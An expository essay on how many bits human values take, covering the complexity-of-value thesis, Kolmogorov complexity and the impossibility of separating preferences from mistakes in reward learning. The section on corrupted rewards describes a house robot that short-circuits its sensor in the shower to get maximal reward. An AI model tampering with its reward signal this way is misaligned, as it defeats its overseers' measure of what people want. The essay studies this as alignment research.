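# How Many Bits Human Values Take When Behavior Cannot Separate Preferences from Mistakes

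## What a bit count of human values measures

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems to pursue what people want. One of its oldest arguments starts from the claim that human values take many bits to specify, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If so, a programmer who writes down a short goal will miss most of what people care about, and so will a training process whose feedback carries little information about it. Writers sometimes estimate the number of bits and reason from that estimate. The number could count several different things, and whether it is any good depends on which one it counts.

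### The complexity-of-value thesis

The claim is usually called the complexity-of-value thesis. Yudkowsky, in *Complexity of value*, a reference article on the AI Alignment Forum, states it with a condition. If somebody tried to write an AI that does right things "without further looking at humans", and so without taking in a large amount of human advice later, its preferences would have to contain a large amount of data. Yudkowsky expresses the same condition when he words the thesis as the absence of any "simple and non-meta solution". A reply in the comments under Arbital's *Complexity of value*, a copy of the article on another site, explains that a meta solution adds a level of indirection. For instance, the AI asks people about unclear cases or models what they want. An earlier wording in the revision history of LessWrong's *complexity of value* gives two examples, a rule that learns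 from labeled instances and a framework that explicitly models humans. The thesis therefore allows for a short program that learns human values, but not one that already contains them.

The older LessWrong wiki's *Complexity of value* has no such condition. Its thesis is that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, a measure of description length explained below.

Much of the support for this thesis comes from lists of values and examples of simple goals that go wrong. The philosopher William Frankena listed things that many cultures value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. Yudkowsky argues that these values do not reduce to one another. An AI that cares only about happiness, and has little power, might give people some freedom because freedom makes them happier. With more power, it would find a more direct route, such as creating a great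 many brains in a state of permanent maximal happiness, and would no longer provide freedom. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, make the same point with a genie that literally enforces its owner's chosen moral theory across the universe. Told to minimize human suffering, it painlessly kills everyone. These cases are good evidence against particular short goals, but they don't show how long a correct one would be. Yudkowsky grants that nobody can settle the thesis without first choosing an account of what makes something valuable.

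A counting argument also suggests that short principles will fail to capture human values, but it does not prove it. Most 1,000-byte strings have no much shorter description. Yudkowsky notes that fewer than 1 in 1,024 could be compressed even to 990 bytes, and the true fraction is far smaller, below 1 in 2^79, because ten bytes are eighty bits. These figures apply to strings drawn at random, and human values did not arise at random. The argument still puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a short principle, which seems fair.

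Complexity alone would not make a small omission dangerous, so Yudkowsky adds a separate claim, the fragility of value. An AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte specification might produce none of the value instead of 95% of it, for example because the missing 50 bytes required that somebody be conscious to enjoy the result. Weak training signals can leave such a gap, because training does not determine those 50 bytes if no labeled example depends on them.

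It is less clear how much the exact size matters. One commenter on the Arbital copy argues that people are plainly not sure enough of a simple goal to commit to it irrevocably, and doubts that further degrees of complexity make any difference to policy. That seems right for the advice "do not hard-code a goal", which requires only that the count is not tiny. But comparing the count with another quantity, such as the information in a set of training data, requires knowing much more about its size.

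### Policies, reward functions, planners and splits

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) defines values as systematic preferences, most of them implicit, meaning that people rely on them when making decisions without being aware of it. People therefore cannot simply list their values for someone else to count, and the natural place to look for those values is in what people do.

Suppose a shopper tells friends she wants to diet and then buys chocolate at the till. She may want the chocolate and talk about dieting because her friends approve of it. Or she may want to diet but fail when sweets are within reach.

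Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, provide terms for the difference. Her *policy*, π, is the rule that gives what she does in every situation, including situations nobody has observed. It covers both the remark to her friends and the purchase. A *reward function*, R, scores states and actions and represents what she wants. A *planner*, p, is a function that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her rationality and all her error, including her foresight, her forgetfulness and her lack of self-control at the till. A *split*, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a compatible pair, is a planner and a reward function that together produce her actual policy, so p(R) = π.

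At the till, the two readings look like this:

| Reading | Reward for chocolate | Reward for no chocolate | Planner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She wants chocolate | 1 | 0 | Take the option with the higher reward | Buys chocolate |
| She wants to diet and fails | 0 | 1 | Take the option with the higher reward, unless sweets are within reach; then take the sweets | Buys chocolate |

The two opposite reward functions fit the same behavior, but an assistant that served the first would fetch her chocolate, while one that served the second would keep it out of the house.

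People make such judgments all the time. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) reports experiments on a similar case, in which 120 subjects saw an agent walk to a donut store after two earlier episodes had suggested a preference for a vegetarian cafe. The subjects then rated explanations, some of which attributed the detour to a bias or a false belief, and others to a desire for variety, a long walk, or donuts. The earlier episodes help a person choose among these explanations only if the person also has some idea of how people make mistakes.

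### Counting bits

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x in a chosen programming language. In Python, `print("0"*10**6)` outputs a million zeros and is 16 characters long, or 128 bits at eight bits a character, so K is at most about 128. A program that outputs a million random decimal digits has to contain the digits themselves, because they have no pattern to exploit. At about 3.32 bits a digit, that takes roughly 3.3 million bits. Bédard (2025) explains in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* that nearly all strings are similarly incompressible, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one binary string in 1,024 has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

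No program can compute K for every string. Bédard's proof goes by contradiction. If such a program existed, somebody could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds n bits. The search program would contain the K-computing program, a little extra code and the number n, so for a large enough n it would be shorter than n bits. But it would print a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. Writing a specification of human values shows that their bit count is no higher than the specification's length. The claim that human values take many bits is harder to prove, because it requires showing that no short specification exists.

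K also puts no limit on running time. Yudkowsky considers a Turing machine (a simple idealized computer) with perhaps 100 states that finds value by re-running evolutionary histories, discarding a hundred billion intelligent species until one resembles humanity. If such a machine exists, its description is short, but nobody could or should run it. Yudkowsky therefore restricts the thesis to "viable and acceptable" methods of building AI. The restriction is sensible, but it means the thesis could be true even if K, taken strictly, is small.

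The bit count also depends on the choice of programming language. Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another, given an interpreter, so a short program in one language becomes a program in the other once the interpreter is added. In the notation of *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015), K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + K_U(V), where the last term is the length of a program that makes computer U imitate computer V. The same bound holds with U and V swapped, so the two counts differ by at most a constant that depends on the two languages and not on x, a result called the invariance theorem.

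The constant can be large. *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024) points out that a language with a built-in command for an object makes that object's complexity trivially small. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a language in which the string "0" stands for one particular planner and reward function. Sterkenburg (2026) writes in *Solomonoff induction* that, for a given sequence, the difference between two choices of machine "can be literally anything". But Kolmogorov, quoted in Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff's *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?* (2004), supposed that reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so the complexity of the text of *War and Peace* is effectively unique.

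The count then depends on what "reasonable" means, and nobody has a formal definition. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes one attempt to find natural machines as remarkable but unsuccessful. Requiring that a language have a short interpreter on some reference machine doesn't solve the problem, because the reference machine still has to be chosen. How much the choice matters depends on how many bits values take. If they took 8,000 bits, the 1,000 bytes of Yudkowsky's illustration, a shift of 500 bits would change the figure by about 6%, and a shift of 20,000 bits would be two and a half times the figure itself. If they took a hundred million bits, neither shift would matter much.

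*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends the measure by arguing that the choice of machine affects predictions only for short sequences, and that putting prior knowledge in front of a short sequence largely removes the problem. The first argument doesn't help much here, because it concerns a sequence that keeps growing, whereas a reward function is one fixed object. Adding prior knowledge does help, but it changes the quantity being measured.

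That changed quantity is conditional complexity. K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. The program that prints the million random digits shrinks from 3.3 million bits to one short instruction when it is given a copy of them. Extra data never raises the count by more than a constant, because a program can ignore it. *The Value of a Prompt* (2026) measures complexity relative to a language model, where a single token (a word or piece of a word) may raise the probability of a long output by hundreds of bits, much as a short key decrypts a long message. An AI that already has a detailed model of people might likewise need few additional bits to identify what they want. Yudkowsky's condition excludes this case, so a small conditional count would not refute the thesis.

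Description length can also guide belief. A *simplicity prior* gives explanations with shorter descriptions more initial probability, typically halving the probability for each extra bit. An explanation ten bits longer than its rival then starts out 1,024 times less likely. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) compares two Python programs, one that prints zeros forever and a longer one that prints ten zeros and then ones. After ten zeros, the prior makes another zero more likely. In a language with different primitive operations, the second program can be the shorter one, which makes a one more likely. The choice of language affects these probabilities more than it affects the bit count. A relative shift of 100 bits is negligible in a total of a million, but it multiplies the odds between two explanations by 2^100, about 10^30.

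The LessWrong wiki argues that because human values are highly complex, a random AGI (an AI with general abilities) is highly unlikely to maximize them. This follows if AI goals are drawn roughly from a simplicity prior. Developers who train a system on human writing and feedback aren't drawing its goals that way, so the conditional count is more relevant to their system.

### What the number might refer to

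"The number of bits in human values" could mean any of these:

- K(π), the complexity of the policy. This covers everything a person would do, including slips of the tongue and the route to work, and few people would call most of it values.
- K(R), the complexity of the reward function alone. This is what "value bit count" means from here on.
- K(p, R), the complexity of planner and reward function together. It includes a description of the person's errors. It cannot be much smaller than K(π), since running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, and it says little about how the bits divide between the halves; in a degenerate split, one half holds all of them.
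- K(R|D), the complexity of the reward function given other data D. The data might be the policy, a brain scan or a library of human writing, and each choice gives a different number.

An estimate of one of these quantities is not an estimate of another. Someone who estimates how much information a person's behavior contains has estimated something close to K(π), and needs a further argument to estimate K(R).

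The complexity-of-value thesis is most naturally a claim about K(R), but K(R) is a number only once somebody has specified which reward function R is the person's. K(π) doesn't have this problem, because a person has one policy regardless of how anyone interprets it. The shopper's policy fits both a reward function that favors chocolate and one that favors the diet. If her behavior can't determine which is hers, it is unclear whether her reward function has a definite size.

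## Choosing the behavior to explain, and what it leaves undecided

The shopper bought chocolate once. To infer her reward function from her behavior, we first have to decide how much behavior to explain. We could explain only the choices somebody observed, or her full policy, which also covers what she would do in shops she will never enter.

These are different objects, because observed choices don't determine the rest of a policy. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove this even when the agent maximizes a goal the observer can measure and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the observed setting. Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Two models of the disease that the AI might have learned agree on every outcome frequency in the observed setting.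 Now suppose the AI starts treating patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. In one model, the first treatment works for 20% of these patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the figures are 80% and 40%. An observer who knows the AI's goal and its whole track record still can't tell which treatment it will choose.

Armstrong and Mindermann avoid this problem by assuming that the observer knows the person's policy and the environment perfectly, which no real observer does. They assume this to separate learning what a person does from interpreting it. An observer with the full policy can already predict every action, so more data cannot settle whatever remains undecided. This makes their negative results stronger. The full policy is also the right record of behavior to use for K(π).

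### Rescaling and reward shaping

Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers reward functions from behavior. It usually assumes that the agent chooses optimally or errs at random in a known way. Even under these assumptions, more than one reward function fits the same behavior.

One reason is that rewards can be rescaled. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive number, leaves optimal behavior the same in every environment. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states express the same incentives as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. This ambiguity is harmless, but it can inflate a bit count. Multiplying a reward function by a number with a million random digits would add millions of bits to its description without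 changing what the person wants. Amin and Singh rescale each reward function so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, which removes the extra bits but adds a short program to the description.

That convention doesn't cover a constant reward function. An agent with such a reward gets the same amount whatever it does, so every policy is optimal and no experiment can rule the reward out. Amin and Singh don't require an algorithm to identify this case.

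Reward shaping is less innocent. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economists and machine learning researchers infer preferences, and they give the general form. Take any reward function R and any function h that assigns a number to each state. Then this reward function produces the same behavior as R:

R_h(s, a) = R(s, a) + β Σ h(s′) T(s′|s, a) − h(s)

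Here s is the current state, a is the action, s′ is a possible next state, and the sum runs over all next states. T(s′|s, a) is the probability of reaching s′, and β, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount the agent applies to rewards one step later. (The survey writes p for T, but p stands for the planner here.) Moving to s′ adds βh(s′) to the agent's reward, and acting there one step later subtracts h(s′). The discount multiplies that subtraction by β, so the two cancel. Over a whole path only −h of the starting state is left, which is the same for every plan, so the ranking of plans doesn't change.

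A small example shows the cancellation and its limits. The shopper can take an aisle that leads to a till with sweets or one that leads to a plain till. Her reward is 1 for choosing the plain aisle and 0 for everything else. Let β be 0.9, and let h be 10 at the sweets till and 0 elsewhere. Under the shaped reward, the sweets aisle gives 0.9 × 10 = 9 immediately and −10 at the till, which is −9 after discounting, so the total is 0. The plain aisle still gives 1, so she takes it under either reward function. Then the shop removes the sweets till, and both aisles lead to the plain one. She still prefers the plain aisle under the original reward, by 1 to 0, but under the shaped reward, with its numbers unchanged, the other aisle now gives 9 without the later −10, so she switches.

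If the observer knows the transition probabilities, the discount and the agent's rule for choosing, shaping is the only ambiguity left. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, states this for agents who choose better actions with higher probability according to a fixed formula. But that ambiguity is wide. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that every true reward function has an alternative that is indistinguishable from it in the training environment and can be given any values wherever a new environment works differently.

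Economists often deal with this by assuming they already know the reward of one action in each state. Kang calls this a normalization rather than a restriction, since the model can still fit any behavior. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a model with a wrong assumption can fit the observed behavior perfectly and still give wrong predictions once the environment changes. Both descriptions are accurate, since the assumption does no harm while the environment stays the same.

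Varied environments are a better remedy, where an observer can get them. Rawat and Rust report that *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) proves that behavior in two environments with sufficiently different transition probabilities determines the reward up to a constant. Amin and Singh show that if an experimenter can set any transition probabilities on a fixed set of states, a small, logarithmic number of experiments recovers the reward as far as possible. Watching the shopper before and after the shop moved its till would be a modest experiment of this kind.

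A record from a single environment therefore would not determine the value bit count K(R), even for a perfectly rational person, because h can be arbitrarily complicated and R_h becomes complicated with it. A full policy, which includes her behavior in rearranged shops, would remove most of the freedom in choosing h, provided the observer knows how she turns rewards into choices.

### Unknown rationality

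Nobody has that knowledge about people, so Armstrong and Mindermann add unknown rationality as another source of ambiguity and show how much it leaves undecided.

Their Theorem 1 has two parts. First, for every policy π and reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. Second, for every planner p that can produce π, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

To prove the first part, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for the chosen R. The second part only restates what it means for a planner to be able to produce π.

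So a reward function that gives the shopper 1 for every banknote she burns is compatible with everything she does, if it is paired with a planner that is a stored copy of her behavior. Nobody would believe this account of her, and Armstrong and Mindermann agree that the theorem is unsurprising when the planner can be anything. But the ambiguity doesn't depend on absurd planners, as the two readings of her purchase showed. The next section tests an obvious reply, which is to prefer simpler explanations.

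Observing behavior in more environments helps only if the list of planners is fixed. Suppose she also orders groceries online, with no sweets within reach, and leaves out the chocolate. Of the two readings, only the one in which she wants to keep to her diet but has weak self-control still fits. But another planner could take the higher reward when sweets are within reach and the lower reward otherwise. With this planner, she wants the chocolate, and her mistake is to give it up out of guilt whenever she plans ahead. Some people would describe themselves that way. Each new environment rules out some planners, but somebody can always propose another that fits all the behavior observed so far.

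The same gap appears in probabilistic terms. Armstrong and Mindermann write the probability of a policy given a reward function as P(π|R) = Σ P(π|R, p) P(p), where the sum runs over planners. Without P(p), a prior probability for each planner, the left side is undefined. Suppose an observer has seen only the purchase at the till, considers the two reward functions equally likely, and gives probability q to the weak-willed planner and 1 − q to the rational one. If the shopper wants chocolate, she buys it under either planner. If she wants to diet, she buys it only under the weak-willed one, with probability q. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she wants chocolate is 1/(1 + q), which is 91% if q is 0.1 and 53% if q is 0.9. The observer did not get q from her behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra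 assumption.

### What ignorance of the reward can cost

An assistant may not be able to find a cautious course of action that does reasonably well whatever the person wants. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows the difficulty for agents whose observed reward may differ from the true one. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading. The robot could treat the shower reading as false and bake cakes, but perhaps the cake reading is false and the shower is really good. If any kind of corruption is possible, the robot cannot tell from its observations which reading is false.

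Their measure is regret, the amount of true reward a policy loses compared with the best policy for someone who knew the true reward. The proof pairs every reward function R, with values between 0 and 1, with its reverse, 1 − R. For each way of corrupting R there is a way of corrupting 1 − R that gives the agent exactly the same observations, so the agent behaves identically in both cases. Over t steps, a policy that earns x under R earns t − x under the reverse. Let M be the most that any policy can earn under R, and m the least. Then:

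- the regret under R is M − x;
- the regret under 1 − R is (t − m) − (t − x) = x − m.

A policy's regrets under R and under its reverse add up to M − m, which is the largest regret any policy could have under R. At least one of the two is therefore at least half of M − m. Choosing the R for which M − m is largest gives the theorem that every policy risks at least half the maximal regret. Suppose that over ten steps the best policy earns 10 under R and the worst earns 0. A policy that earns 7 has a regret of 3 under R and 7 under the reverse. A policy that earns 5 has a regret of 5 either way, and no policy can guarantee less.

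Armstrong and Mindermann apply the bound to human behavior by treating a person's policy as a corrupted version of the policy that would be best for that person. Theorem 1 rules out no reward function, including the reversed one.

This is a worst-case result. It gives no reason to think the reversed reward function is likely, and an observer with even rough probabilities over reward functions could expect to do much better. Everitt and colleagues say the result is not surprising, since allowing every corruption removes any connection between observed and true reward. They then get positive results by assuming that some states are safe from corruption and that only a limited number of the others are corrupt.

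For cases in between, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) measures how uninformative the data are for a given use. It takes all the reward functions that still fit the data, called the feasible set, and picks the option whose worst loss over that set is smallest. The size of that loss is the measure. An assistant that carries the shopper's bags loses little by not knowing whether she wants chocolate, while one that stocks her kitchen may lose a lot. Even a small loss can leave the number of bits uncertain, because two feasible reward functions may lead to the same action in every case that matters and still have descriptions of very different lengths.

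### A biased user who looks unbiased

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) find a similar ambiguity with a much more ordinary planner. Their user repeatedly chooses among several options, a setup known as a multi-armed bandit. Option k succeeds with a fixed probability μ_k, which the user doesn't know. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The user updates beliefs correctly by Bayes' rule and chooses by Thompson sampling. In each round, the user draws one success rate per option from current beliefs and takes the option with the highest draw.

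The only flaw is in perception. A user with a static bias perceives a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v, whatever the user believed beforehand. Option k then seems to succeed at the rate

ν_k = uμ_k + v(1 − μ_k).

The theorem is that over any number of rounds, this user facing options with success rates μ produces exactly the same distribution of choices as an unbiased user facing options with success rates ν. The proof goes round by round. Both users start with the same beliefs, so they choose each option with the same probability. If they choose option k, each registers a success with probability ν_k. They update in the same way on what they register, so they enter the next round with the same distribution of beliefs. An observer who sees the choices but not the outcomes therefore cannot tell the two users apart.

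Biechy and colleagues simulate a case with u = 0.75 and v = 0.15. Option 3 in the table then has a perceived rate of 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.51. The last column applies a harsher bias to the same options, using u = 0.30 and v = 0.80 from another of their tests.

| Option | True rate μ | Perceived rate, mild bias | Perceived rate, harsh bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
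| 3 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.625 |

The mild bias narrows the gaps between the options but keeps their order, so the user still drifts toward option 3, the best. The harsh bias reverses the order, so the user settles on option 1, the worst of the four, and acts exactly like an unbiased person for whom option 1 is the best. An observer who assumed the choices reflected the user's preferences would get the ranking backward.

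Watching for longer doesn't help. An observer who starts 30% confident that the user is the biased one of such a pair will still be 30% confident after a million choices. Any method that guesses from choices alone must be wrong at least half the time for one of the two users. In simulations by Biechy and colleagues, standard classifiers were right 50% of the time, as the theorem implies.

The result depends on hiding the outcomes from the observer. An observer who also saw which choices succeeded could tell the two users apart, and one did in the simulations. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows the environment and would presumably have that information. So the bandit theorem doesn't strengthen Theorem 1, but it covers a more realistic situation, because when a success is private, such as enjoying a meal, nobody else can look up the true success rate.

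### Forcing failures to expose a bias

An observer who intervenes can sometimes do better. Biechy and colleagues also model confirmation bias. A user with this bias registers every success correctly but increasingly perceives an option's failures as successes as confidence in it grows. The bias can keep the user choosing an inferior option permanently. In one simulation with four options, biased users had lost 17 times as much reward as unbiased ones after 1,000 rounds.

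The same stubbornness makes the bias detectable. The observer has the user pick one option repeatedly and makes it fail every time. Suppose the user starts with the confidence that five successes and one failure would give under a simple counting rule, which is an expected success rate of 5/6, or 83%. After 16 forced failures, an unbiased user expects a success rate of 5/22, about 23%, and will probably switch to another option. A biased user who perceived all 16 as successes expects 21/22, about 95%, and stays. Biechy and colleagues prove that, if the user starts out confident enough, a long enough run of failures can reduce the error in separating the two types to any level above a limit set by that initial confidence. In their simulations, about 16 rounds were enough for 95% accuracy, compared with a guaranteed bound of 260. A gentler version, which spoils the outcome only when the user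 picks the option unprompted, took 27 rounds but imposed fewer failures on unbiased users, 9.6 on average instead of 16.1.

The method doesn't work for every bias. If a user with a static bias never mistakes a failure for a success (v = 0), a forced failure looks the same to that user as to an unbiased one, so the test can't tell them apart. If v is above zero, interventions break the equivalence, but Biechy and colleagues leave open which ones would identify the bias. They also leave open whether observation alone could reveal confirmation bias, since their impossibility theorem covers only static bias.

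They also acknowledge that sixteen failures in a row would frustrate most people or drive them away, and they say that nobody should fabricate outcomes for real users. Their evidence for the interventions comes from simulations, not human subjects, and real choices may also reflect habits, attitudes to risk or changing goals.

That last limit matters most for the bit count. The test works because the observer has assumed in advance that the user is one of two types. Without that assumption, someone who keeps choosing an option that fails sixteen times may be loyal to it or may enjoy the gamble, in which case persistence is a preference, not a mistake. A full policy already includes how the person would respond to forced failures and to every other experiment anyone could run, and Theorem 1 still applies to it. Choosing among the remaining splits requires a rule that doesn't come from the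 behavior, and the most familiar candidate is simplicity.

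## Trying simplicity as the rule for splitting behavior

The rule is to consider every split that yields the person's policy and keep the one with the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that simplicity doesn't help, at least not by itself. Armstrong had expected it to, as he recalls in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*. Scientists reject a stored copy of the data as an explanation on similar grounds, so one might expect the rule to reject a planner that is a stored copy of the shopper's behavior. The result is also surprising because simplicity solves a very similar problem in prediction.

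### Why simplicity works for prediction

No Free Lunch theorems show that no learning method beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) give a version for classification in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, where a learner sees the correct labels of some items and guesses the rest. If there are two labels and every possible labeling is equally likely, every method gets half of the unseen items wrong on average. Under that assumption, even after a thousand years of blue skies, the sky would be as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

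A simplicity prior drops the assumption that all labelings are equally likely. Lattimore and Hutter prove that some method then does better than chance, though they call this result "extremely weak". Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give more reason for optimism. They show that real datasets are far more compressible than random ones, and they use a bound on how badly a simple rule can generalize. With probability at least 1 − δ,

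error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where K is the length of the learned rule in bits and n is the number of training cases. For a rule of 1,000 bits and a δ of 1%, the last term is about 19 percentage points with 10,000 cases and 1.9 points with a million.

Data also make up for a poor prior. Suppose a predictor mixes many theories, each with a prior weight, and loses −log₂ q bits whenever it gave probability q to what happened. Sterkenburg shows that its total loss exceeds that of any theory in the mix by at most −log₂ w bits, where w is that theory's prior weight. If a theory has a weight of 2^−100, the predictor therefore loses at most 100 bits more than that theory, whether it makes a thousand predictions or a billion.

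Favoring simple rules can still mislead a learner whose data are badly chosen. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, the items are the sixteen four-bit strings, and the correct label is the first bit. A learner that sees only the eight strings starting with 0 will probably settle on the simplest rule that fits, "always 0", and get the other eight wrong. If the examples are chosen by coin toss instead, the learner will very likely find the right rule.

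In each of these cases, simplicity matters less as data come in. But no observation can distinguish between two splits of the same full policy, so data never change the relative odds the prior gives them.

### Three degenerate splits

We can see which splits a simplicity prior would favor by reducing the shopper's life to two states and two actions. Her whole policy π is to buy chocolate at the till with sweets and leave it out when she orders online. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three splits that yield any such policy.

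The first pair combines the *indifferent planner*, p_π, with a reward of zero for everything. This planner comes from the proof of Theorem 1 and always returns π. The second pair uses the *greedy planner*, p_g, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward in the current state. Its reward function, R_π, gives 1 for the action π would take and 0 for any other. The third pair negates both parts of the second. The anti-greedy planner, −p_g, takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and −R_π gives −1 for the action π would take and 0 for any other.

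| Split | At the till: reward for buying / not buying | Online: reward for buying / not buying | Planner | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Return π | Buys at the till, not online |
| (p_g, R_π) | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Take the higher reward | Buys at the till, not online |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Take the lower reward | Buys at the till, not online |

In the first split, she wants nothing and acts by rote. In the second, she wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake. In the third, she always does the worst thing she could by her own standards.

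### Why these splits are nearly the shortest

The proof starts from any split that fits the policy π. Running that split's planner on its reward function produces π, and a few fixed instructions turn π into a degenerate split. If the programming language can express those instructions briefly, the degenerate split is at most slightly longer than the original split, even if the original is the shortest split that fits π.

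Armstrong and Mindermann use six basic operations:

1. Attach the zero reward to a planner, giving (p, 0).
2. Attach the greedy planner to a reward function, giving (p_g, R).
3. Run a planner on a reward function, giving the policy p(R).
4. Reverse both halves of a split, giving (−p, −R). The planner −p flips the sign of its reward function and then does what p would do, so −p(R) = p(−R).
5. Turn a policy into its indifferent planner, p_π.
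6. Turn a policy into the reward function R_π.

Operations 3, 5 and 1, in that order, turn any compatible split into (p_π, 0). Operations 3, 6 and 2 turn it into (p_g, R_π), and adding operation 4 gives (−p_g, −R_π). Operation 4 alone gives the reversed split. A language is *c-reasonable* if none of these four sequences raises the Kolmogorov complexity of a planner and reward function by more than c bits.

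Proposition 7 is that in a c-reasonable language, all three degenerate splits are within c bits of the shortest compatible split. This follows because each of the first three sequences turns the shortest split into a degenerate split at most c bits longer.

By Proposition 8, reversing any compatible split changes its complexity by at most c bits. The reversed split still fits the behavior, because −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Reversing adds at most c bits, and a second reversal restores the original, so reversing can't remove more than c bits either. The intended split (p*, R*) is compatible, so the reward function −R*, which ranks everything the opposite way, belongs to a compatible split of nearly the same complexity.

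A reversed split can look ordinary. If the intended account is that the shopper wants to diet but takes sweets when they are within reach, the reversed account is the earlier one, in which she wants the chocolate but gives it up out of guilt whenever she plans ahead.

Neither proposition settles whether the intended split is longer than the shortest one, which takes separate arguments.

### What "within c bits" allows

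How much the propositions show depends on the constant c. A reviewer of an earlier draft for NeurIPS (2018), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, objected that c could be large. The number of splits that count as near the shortest grows exponentially with c, so being one of them means little if c is large. The reviewer asked for an upper bound, but the published paper gives none and requires only that c be intuitively low.

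A rough figure is easy to get. In Python, the greedy planner takes 44 characters:

`lambda R:lambda s:max(A,key=lambda a:R(s,a))`

Given a program `pi` for the policy, R_π takes another 19:

`lambda s,a:pi(s)==a`

At eight bits a character, that comes to 504 bits. Reversing a planner and a reward function takes about 48 characters, or 384 bits. A c of about 600 bits should be enough for Python, including a little code to connect the pieces.

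If the shortest split takes a million bits, 600 bits is 0.06% of its length. But a simplicity prior could favor one of these splits over another by a factor of up to 2^600, or about 10^180. So a bound of c bits keeps the splits close in length but still allows them to have very different probabilities. In prediction, data would eventually outweigh such a factor, but two splits of one policy predict the same behavior, so observing more of it can't change the factor between them.

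The choice of language could even favor the intended split. In Python, the shortest program for the reversed split may well be the program for the intended one plus two sign changes, and the prior would then give the intended split much more weight than its reverse. But that advantage would come from a convention. Control engineers often express goals as costs to minimize, and in a language built around costs, the reversed split could be the one that needs no extra minus signs. Anyone who trusts Python's ranking needs a reason to prefer Python, and simplicity can't provide one. So it seems right to treat differences smaller than c as ties.

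An unreasonable language can favor any split. For example, a language in which "0" stands for one chosen split is c-reasonable only for an enormous c, so both propositions still hold but rule out almost nothing. Such a language could pick out the intended split, but only if its designer already knew that split.

When developers train a model, they penalize complexity through regularization, which is more practical than computing Kolmogorov complexity. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, wrote in a note introducing Armstrong's post that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and only suggests that regularization would fail too. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, narrows the gap between Kolmogorov complexity and weight decay, a common form of regularization that keeps a neural network's weights small. For networks that apply the same layers repeatedly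 and store weights at a fixed precision, Musat proves that the smallest weight norm (a measure of the weights' total size) needed to compute a function approaches K/log₂ K, in suitable units, as the function's Kolmogorov complexity K grows.

Musat's theorem concerns a ratio, so it is too coarse to distinguish between functions of nearly equal length. For functions of 1,000,000 and 1,000,600 bits, the formula gives about 50,172 and 50,200, a difference of 0.06%. The true minimum norms may differ from the formula by more than that, in either direction. Weight decay also somewhat favors short programs, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to favor the intended split over a degenerate one of nearly equal length.

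### Proposed repairs

One proposal is to count running time as well as length. The greedy planner looks slow because it has to look up the reward for every available action, and each lookup of R_π runs the whole policy. Choosing among 1,000 products takes 1,000 runs. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures. One adds the logarithm of the running time to the lengths of the two programs, so the extra runs raise the total by only about 10 bits. The other adds the running time itself, so 999 extra runs could raise the total by far more than c.

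Their Proposition 10 shows that neither measure removes the problem. The indifferent planner never uses its reward function, so it takes about as long as the policy itself, and (p_π, 0) stays near the minimum. The two greedy splits need the extra assumption that the planner receives the reward function as source code. A greedy planner can then check whether the code has the form "run π and return 1 if the action matches". If it does, the planner runs π once and returns the result. Otherwise, it searches through the actions. This check leaves its choices unchanged but makes it about as fast as the policy.

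The extra assumption changes the setup, since a planner was originally a function of rewards, regardless of how they were written down. But without it, a single degenerate split near the minimum is enough to make the repair fail. Proposition 10 doesn't cover the reversed split, although a reversed planner only has to flip the sign of each reward it looks up.

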